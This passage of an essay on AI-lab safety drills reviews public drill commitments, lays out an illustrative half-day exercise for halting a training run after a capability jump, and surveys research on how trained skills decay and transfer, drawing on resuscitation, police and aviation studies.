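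CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise by a Washington think tank in which members of two US House committees played the US government and an AI agent played the Chinese government. The agent was trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. A lab could similarly use a model to play rivals and officials, which would make exercises cheaper to repeat.

These projects are a good source of scenarios for a lab, and they show where experienced people get stuck. But none of them appears to have tested whether its players later made better decisions, so they provide almost no evidence that playing such a game improves judgement.

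### OpenAI's promise of safety drills

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out a plan for safety drills. The Safety Advisory Group would call for them, with a recommended minimum of one a year, and the preparedness team would manage them. The drills were meant to build "muscle memory" for foreseeable emergencies. OpenAI also wanted to know whether its default responses would hold up under the pressures of its business and culture, which is a good reason for a lab to hold drills.

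In April 2025, OpenAI listed "Deprioritize safety drills" among the changes in the second version of the framework. It said it was turning to continuous red-teaming and assessment of its safeguards, which it considered more durable. OpenAI didn't say in the list whether any drills had taken place.

This change has some merit, because red-teaming can go on all year and might have found the fault in the automatic shutdown that failed in September 2026. But red-teaming mainly tests safeguards. It gives no practice to an engineer who has never ordered a halt, and it won't reveal that two executives each think the other has the final say.

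Both versions of the framework include a fast track for a severe risk that develops quickly. The advisory group reviews the case urgently, and its chair coordinates an immediate reaction with the company's leaders. In an example from OpenAI's 2023 version, the preparedness team discovers a much better way of prompting models and forecasts that a model in training will reach critical hacking ability within six months. The advisory group and the chief executive agree, the board doesn't overrule them, and no rival launches anything. A drill could show how the same process works when people disagree.

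OpenAI has a written plan for AI safety incidents. Under this plan, described in its May 2026 governance framework, staff detect, investigate and report incidents, and may hold a retrospective afterwards. The framework's section on the plan doesn't mention rehearsing it. Drills could return, because the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

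Like OpenAI, Anthropic has promised rehearsals. Its 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to exercises for incidents, including a pause in training. Labs may also hold drills without publishing anything about them, so public documents are a poor guide to how common drills are.

### A half-day exercise for eight people

The following exercise is an illustration, and nobody has tested it. It takes one morning and involves eight people who would handle a real capability jump:

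- the safety lead on duty, who acts as incident lead
- a tracker, who keeps the log
- the head of evaluations
- a researcher from the evaluations team
- the engineer in charge of the training run
- a security engineer
- a lawyer
- the head of communications

A facilitator runs the exercise, a colleague plays everyone outside the room, and two observers keep score.

Every night, the lab tests a model in training on 50 hacking tasks. The model solved six on Monday, and on Tuesday it solves 18, or 36 per cent. Under the lab's written plan, any score above 30 per cent halts the run and leaves only the test team with access to the model. The safety lead may change this default and must confirm or lift the halt by noon the next day. The facilitator doesn't hand out the plan, because the observers want to see whether anyone looks for it.

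Beforehand, the organisers toss a coin to decide whether the model really can solve more than 30 per cent of the tasks. If the danger were real every time, the exercise would reward whoever was most alarmed. All the evidence that players receive has to fit both outcomes.

| Time | What the players learn | What they have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 9:20 | The score has tripled overnight | Whether to halt the run, and who keeps access |
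| 9:40 | In a rerun, the model solves only nine tasks | Whether the halt still stands |
| 10:00 | The grading program crashed on Tuesday night and lost the records of eight of the 18 successes | Whether to treat the jump as a grading error |
| 10:20 | The researcher receives a private card with evidence that the jump is real | Whether to speak up; for the others, what to do with an objection |
| 10:50 | It is now Thursday morning in the scenario, and a rival launches a model that it calls an expert hacker | Whether this changes the halt or the lab's own launch |
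| 11:15 | A government official phones | Who answers, and what to tell her |
| 11:35 | The noon deadline arrives | Whether to keep, change or lift the halt |

The debrief begins at 11:45 and lasts an hour, followed by 15 minutes to assign fixes.

**The first score.** A good team finds the trigger, and the lead orders the halt within a few minutes. She then asks which saved copies of the model people can still use. The common failure is to order a rerun while training continues. Luck is a poor explanation for the jump, because a gap this large between two nights would occur less than 1 per cent of the time if the model's ability hadn't changed and each task were an independent trial.

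**The rerun.** Across the two runs, the model solved 27 out of 100 tasks. This is just below the trigger, so someone will probably suggest averaging the scores and lifting the halt. It would be better to keep the halt and ask what was different about the second run. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people may later find ways to get more out of it. A score that halves on a rerun also doesn't mean the danger has halved, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If a model succeeds at a task half the time, it will succeed at least once in five independent attempts 97 per cent of the time.

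**The possible grading error.** If all eight successes without records were graded wrongly, the model solved only ten tasks on Tuesday night, which is close to the nine in the rerun. Because this explanation fits so neatly, people may start to say "the grading error" before anyone has shown that there was one. The tracker should list it under guesses. Repeating the eight attempts under the original conditions will take until Thursday evening, after the deadline, so the lead needs to plan for a decision without that result.

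**The dissenting researcher.** According to her card, she happened to watch two of the eight attempts live, and both looked like real break-ins. She also knows that the rerun allowed the model half as many steps per task. Her manager, the head of evaluations, favours grading error as the explanation. The instructions on her card are to act as she would at work.

If the researcher is right about the two attempts, the model solved at least 12 tasks on Tuesday night, twice as many as the night before. A good lead asks everyone for evidence against the leading explanation, which makes it easier for her to speak. The tracker then logs her objection, the reasons for it and the check that could settle it. In a common failure, she mentions the two attempts, her manager answers, and the tracker logs only that the team thinks a grading error is likely.

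**The rival's launch.** A rival announces a new model, and the colleague playing the chief executive phones to ask why the lab is standing still. The team should treat lifting the halt and releasing the model publicly as separate decisions. The rival's launch is no evidence about whether the lab's own model is safe to run internally, so it gives no reason to lift the halt. It might matter for a later public release, but the team would first have to check what the rival's model can do. The failure to watch for is ending the halt early without having learned anything new about the lab's own model.

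**The call from government.** The official has heard a rumour and wants to know whether the model could attack the power grid. She has a meeting in 20 minutes. One authorised person should call her back on a number the lab already has, to verify her identity. That person should then tell her the confirmed facts, how likely the team thinks it is that the ability is real, and when to expect the next update. The head of communications may be tempted to reassure her that it was a testing error, or two people may give her different accounts. Either mistake could do a lot of harm, because officials in the European exercises had to rely on what the developer told them.

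A short extension of the halt is probably best, because the result of the repeated attempts is due that evening and could change the decision. A team could also lift the halt and still score well, as long as the safety lead records her reasons. Teams commonly fail by letting the noon deadline pass without a decision because they are still arguing about how likely the danger is.

### How the observers score it

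Each player privately writes down how likely they think it is that the model can really solve more than 30 per cent of the tasks. They do this after the first score, after the news about the grading program and just before the final decision. They write before discussing so that the first speaker doesn't influence everyone else.

The last column of the table shows the results of an imaginary team.

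| Measure | How observers score it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a first decision | Minutes from the first message until someone repeats a clear order and the lead confirms it | 14 |
| Use of the agreed trigger | 0 if nobody mentions it; 1 if the team finds it but argues about whether it applies; 2 if the team follows it, or the safety lead overrides it and records why | 1 |
| Written probabilities | How many of the 24 estimates players hand in, and how accurate the last eight are | 21 handed in; error of 0.40 |
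| Recorded dissent | 0 if the team never hears the researcher's evidence; 1 if it hears it but doesn't log it; 2 if the log includes the objection, the reasons and a check that could settle it | 1 |

The observers score separately and then compare notes, because they may disagree about what counts as arguing over a trigger. They don't combine the results into one score, because a team that halted the run in two minutes and then ignored the researcher has a serious problem that a single score would hide. Observers could also sort the discussion into assessment, planning and action, as researchers did with fire commanders, but that would require recordings and many hours of work.

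The accuracy of the probabilities is the Brier score, the average of

(p − outcome)²,

where p is a player's estimate and the outcome is 1 if the ability turns out to be real and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Suppose the last eight estimates are 15, 20, 25, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 80 per cent. If the coin toss chose the ending in which the ability is real, the team scores 0.40, worse than if everyone had answered 50 per cent. If it chose the other ending, the same estimates score 0.20, which is better. A single exercise can't show whether a team judges probabilities well, so a lab would need to collect these scores over many exercises with different scenarios.

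The estimates are more useful on the day itself. If the lab's threshold for keeping the halt is 4 per cent, all eight players are far above it, so they can stop arguing about the odds and extend the halt. The observers can also check whether the estimates moved, since the researcher's evidence should make most people think a real ability is more likely. If nobody's estimate rises between the second and third rounds, either she didn't speak or the others didn't take her seriously.

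In the debrief, the imaginary team finds out why its first decision took 14 minutes. It spent nine of them debating whether one score above 30 per cent was enough to halt the run or somebody had to confirm it first. The written plan was ambiguous, so more practice wouldn't have helped. The head of evaluations agrees to change the wording by Friday to "any single run", and the tracker adds a line to the log for objections. A month later, the organisers test both changes with a different capability and a new set of injects.

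## How long training lasts and whether it carries over to unfamiliar crises

A team that passes a retest after a month may still do badly after a year, because trained skills decay when people don't use them. It may also do badly in a crisis unlike any it has rehearsed, if its skills don't transfer to unfamiliar situations. Researchers have much more evidence on decay than on transfer, but a lab facing something unprecedented would depend heavily on transfer.

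### How fast skills fade

Arthur and colleagues (1998) pooled results from 53 articles. Tatel (2023) reports in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* that people in those studies performed almost as well within a day of training as they had straight after it (d = −0.01), but much worse after more than a year without practice (d = −1.40). After a loss of that size, the average person does worse than about 92 per cent of people did straight after training. Skills that rely on thinking and memory faded more (−1.15) than physical ones (−0.75).

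Only three of the results came from more than a year after training, and the losses didn't grow steadily. They averaged about 1.0 after one to seven days but 0.65 after one to three months, probably because researchers used different tasks at different intervals. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* (Wang, 2010) pooled 111 results from training relevant to workplaces and found a smaller average loss (0.38), though the loss was again greater for tasks that required more thinking. Skill at tasks with a fixed sequence of steps, such as halting a training run, also faded more, whereas Arthur and colleagues had found that it faded less.

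The largest review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 457 reports, all on skills that involve movement. When people didn't use a skill, they lost half their gain in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half their gain in speed after about 13 months. An engineer who halts a run mostly has to remember which system to use and the order of the steps, and that knowledge might fade sooner.

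Skills last longer when people learn them well. Tatel cites a 1992 meta-analysis in which overlearning improved retention (d = 0.63). Occasional use also seems to help. In Tatel's own analysis, accuracy fell more slowly when people had some chance to perform the task after training.

### Resuscitation skills after a few months

Resuscitation is a useful comparison for a lab's first hour in a capability jump, because hospital staff have to act within seconds but may go months without needing to. *Impact of structured basic life-support course on nurses' cardiopulmonary resuscitation knowledge* followed 57 nurses for six months after a course. Straight after it, 63 per cent could perform CPR well on their own, but only 16 per cent could six months later. Their skill at giving breaths with a bag and mask lasted, with 93 per cent doing it well after the course and 97 per cent at six months.

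People can therefore keep one skill from a course and lose another. If a lab tests only whether staff can find the emergency plan, it may not notice that they have forgotten how to secure the weights.

*Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* reports that defibrillation skills decline four to six months after training, but that skill at inserting dialysis catheters lasts more than a year. *The effectiveness of training in emergency obstetric care* describes one study in which communication scores also fell, from 78 per cent three months after training to 64 per cent at 16 months.

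### Short, frequent practice

Several trials have compared different intervals between brief practice sessions. *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (2019) reports results for 167 people a year after they were randomly assigned to one of four intervals. *Spaced Versus Massed Learning in Resuscitation Training (EIT #1601)* (Yeung, Djarv and colleagues, 2020) describes another trial, in which Sullivan and colleagues gave nurses 15-minute drills at work and later timed them in a simulated cardiac arrest.

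| Time between sessions | Gave excellent CPR after a year | Median time before nurses began compressions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 58% | – |
| 2 months | – | 13 seconds |
| 3 months | 26% | 14 seconds |
| 6 months | 21% | 21 seconds |
| 12 months | 15% | – |
| Standard training only | – | 33 seconds |

Monthly practice looks far better than the other schedules in the first trial, but it also had the most dropouts. Only 26 people finished, compared with 46 to 48 in each of the other groups. If the monthly group had started with 48 people and none of the dropouts could have given excellent CPR, about 31 per cent of the group could have done so, hardly better than the 26 per cent for practice every three months. That assumption is pessimistic, but busy lab staff would probably drop out of monthly sessions too.

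In Sullivan's trial, practising every two months instead of every three saved only a second. *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills* (Silva, Couto and colleagues, 2025) found no difference between three and six months. The trials support practising more than once a year but don't establish the best interval.

People who are still learning may need sessions closer together. In *Training interval in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues (2020) had nursing students practise four times, at intervals of a day, a week, a month or three months. At the start of the fourth session, the daily group averaged 88 per cent for giving breaths and the quarterly group 68 per cent. But the daily group had last practised one day earlier and the quarterly group three months earlier, so the result is better evidence about learning than about remembering.

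Spreading out a single course has less clear benefits. Patocka, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *A randomized education trial of spaced versus massed instruction*, taught ambulance staff to resuscitate children, either in four weekly sessions or on two consecutive days. Three months later, both groups had kept their gains in chest compressions. Only the weekly group had clearly kept its gains in two other skills, but this finding comes from comparing each group with its own starting level, which is weaker evidence than comparing the groups directly.

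Refreshers may also preserve teamwork. In a trial that Yeung and colleagues describe, some staff had a refresher nine months after a course on resuscitating newborns. Six months later, they scored 18.8 out of 25 for teamwork, compared with 16.2 for staff who had no refresher.

Yeung and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence from all 17 studies in their review as very low. Lee (2026) reviewed 20 studies in *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education* and found that spaced training generally helped people retain skills, but warned of bias in several of the studies. The nearest evidence on real outcomes comes from a hospital programme in which staff practised for three to five minutes a week. Newborn deaths within 24 hours fell from 11.1 to 7.2 per 1,000. The study was observational, so other changes at the hospital could explain some of the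 improvement.

### Whether debriefs slow the loss

Debriefs improve performance soon after training, but there is little sign that they make skills last. In *After-Action Reviews and Long-Term Performance*, Muñoz, Cortéz and colleagues (2022) had students escape from a burning office building in a computer simulation. After each practice session, a randomly chosen half discussed their performance for ten minutes, while the rest read unrelated texts. About 12 weeks later, 84 of them returned and tried to escape from a burning hotel.

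The debriefed group's scores fell slightly more than the other group's and then recovered slightly faster, but both differences could easily be due to chance. The overall fall was not statistically significant either, so there was little decay for debriefs to prevent. In a trial summarised by Muñoz and colleagues, Morgan and colleagues (2009) found a small benefit among practising anaesthetists. Six to nine months after a single simulation with a debrief, the debriefed group's scores were 3.5 per cent higher, while the control group's hadn't changed.

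Muñoz and colleagues suggest that people may forget a debrief's lessons unless they later try to recall them. A month after an exercise, a lab could easily ask everyone to write down from memory what went wrong and what they would now do differently.

### Police officers four months later

Of the 14 pressure-training studies that Low and colleagues pooled, only one tested people again long after the training. In that study, Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans (2011) had 27 police officers shoot at an opponent who sometimes fired back with soap cartridges. At first, all the officers were less accurate under fire. One group then practised under fire and the other without it. Afterwards, being under fire no longer reduced the first group's accuracy, but it reduced the second group's as much as before. The first group still had this advantage four months later.

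*Facing the fear* reported a similar immediate benefit after three one-hour sessions in an earlier experiment with 17 officers. The later result is encouraging for a lab that can't train its safety leads every month, because it shows that the benefit can last. But it comes from one small study, and the officers' test closely resembled their practice, so it doesn't show whether the benefit would carry over to a different kind of decision, such as whether to enter a building.

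### Routine and adaptive expertise

Skills can be hard to transfer even when the real event resembles the training. According to the American Heart Association's *Part 12*, people struggle to apply their resuscitation skills consistently outside the classroom. A capability jump may resemble the training much less than one cardiac arrest resembles another.

In 1986, the psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished routine expertise from adaptive expertise. People with routine expertise perform familiar tasks quickly and accurately, while people with adaptive expertise also understand why their methods work, so they can change them when conditions change. For example, an engineer with routine expertise knows the command that stops a training run. If the command fails, an engineer with adaptive expertise knows that the run needs permission to request output from the model, and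 looks for another way to withdraw that permission.

Drills alone may not teach people why a step is necessary or what to do if it fails. A trainer can ask them to explain both, but this takes longer than just practising the step.

### Variety, errors and surprise

Airline pilots rehearse emergencies regularly, but they often know what is coming. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots on emergencies such as a stall and an engine failure. The pilots responded well when the emergency happened as it did in training, but some struggled when it came unexpectedly. A lab that always announces its drills could overestimate how well its staff would respond to a real alarm.

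Landman and colleagues (2018) trained 20 airline pilots in a simulator. Half practised with predictable faults, while the other half faced more varied faults that they couldn't anticipate. When a new problem took them by surprise, the pilots who had trained unpredictably handled it better. The sample was small, but this is one of the closest tests of whether training carries over to unfamiliar crises.

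Variety can help with simple skills too. Kerr and Booth (1978) had children practise throwing beanbags at a target. Those who practised from two distances later threw more accurately from a distance in between than children who had practised only from that middle distance. Later experiments on varied practice have had mixed results, so a lab shouldn't assume that any change of scenario will help.

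In error management training, people explore a task with little guidance, and the trainer tells them that mistakes are a useful part of learning. Keith and Frese (2008) pooled 24 studies and found that this method worked better than other training (d = 0.44). The benefit was much larger on tasks that differed from the training (0.80) than on similar ones (0.20). Many of these studies taught people to use software, where mistakes do little harm and the computer shows the result at once. A lab could use the method on a test system, for instance by letting engineers try to cut off access to a model and then search for every remaining way to reach it.

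### Whether rehearsal makes people rigid

Practising one response can stop people from noticing a better one. Luchins (1942) gave people puzzles about measuring water with jars. After several puzzles that all needed the same long method, many people kept using it on puzzles with a much shorter solution.

Teams may have the same problem. Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen (2010) trained teams to operate a simulated unmanned aircraft. Some teams learned a fixed procedure, while others trained with deliberate disruptions to their usual coordination. The teams trained with disruptions generally adapted better to new conditions.

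A lab team that has halted a run in ten drills might do so again when a copy of the model is already running on another company's computers. The halt would do no harm, but the team could feel that it had dealt with the problem and be slow to warn the other company.

Teams should perhaps rehearse how they work together more than what they will do. Marks, Zaccaro and Mathieu (2000) studied 79 student teams in a tank simulation. Training in how to interact, along with briefings from a leader, gave members a better understanding of how their team worked. That understanding and good communication predicted success more strongly in new conditions than in familiar ones. These results support rehearsing teamwork, though students in a simulation are very different from lab executives.

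But ways of communicating can also become rigid. Stachowski, Kaplan and Waller (2009) observed 14 nuclear power plant crews in simulated crises, and the more effective crews followed fewer and simpler fixed patterns of interaction. So a lab should probably standardise only a few things, such as who is in charge, how people confirm an order and the three decision-control questions. Its training exercises can then vary the danger, the timing and who is available.

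### A one-year calendar for a lab

The calendar below is an illustration that nobody has tested. Even where an interval rests on data, the data come from other professions.

| Who trains | What they do | When | Time each | Basis for the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers and safety leads on call | Halt a test run, cut off access and check that both worked | Three times in the first week, then months 3, 6, 9 and 12 | 15 minutes | Data from resuscitation training |
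| Safety leads and their deputies | Handle an unfamiliar alarm under pressure | Months 2, 6 and 10 | 90 minutes | Data from the police study, in which gains lasted at least four months |
| The incident team of eight | Work through a half-day exercise with a new scenario and a surprise | Months 5 and 11 | 4 hours | Judgement |
| The same team | Recall the lessons from memory, then retest the fixes | Months 6 and 12 | 1 hour | Judgement, partly following Muñoz and colleagues |
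| Executives and the board's safety committee | Discuss a release decision that the written plan doesn't cover | Month 8 | 2 hours | Judgement |

A safety lead who took part in everything except the executives' discussion would spend about 16 hours a year on training, and an engineer who did only the short drills would spend less than two. The lab could set the months in advance but keep the exact day and hour of some drills secret.

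Some changes should prompt extra training without waiting for the next date. These rules are also judgement:

- Before the lab trains a new model or changes the system that stops jobs, the engineers on call repeat the halt drill on the new setup.
- Before someone joins the on-call rota, they complete the three first-week drills.
- If a safety lead leaves, the replacement leads a pressure session within a month.
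- If evaluators add a test or change how they score one, they check every trigger that depends on it and spend half an hour with the safety leads on a sample result.

The lab could gradually replace these intervals with ones based on its own records. At each drill, it would record how long the halt took and how many steps people missed. If people are as fast and accurate after three months as they were at the end of the first week, the lab could try six months, which the results from Silva and colleagues suggest may be enough. If they are much worse, it should shorten the interval. A real alarm can replace the next short drill for the people who handled it.
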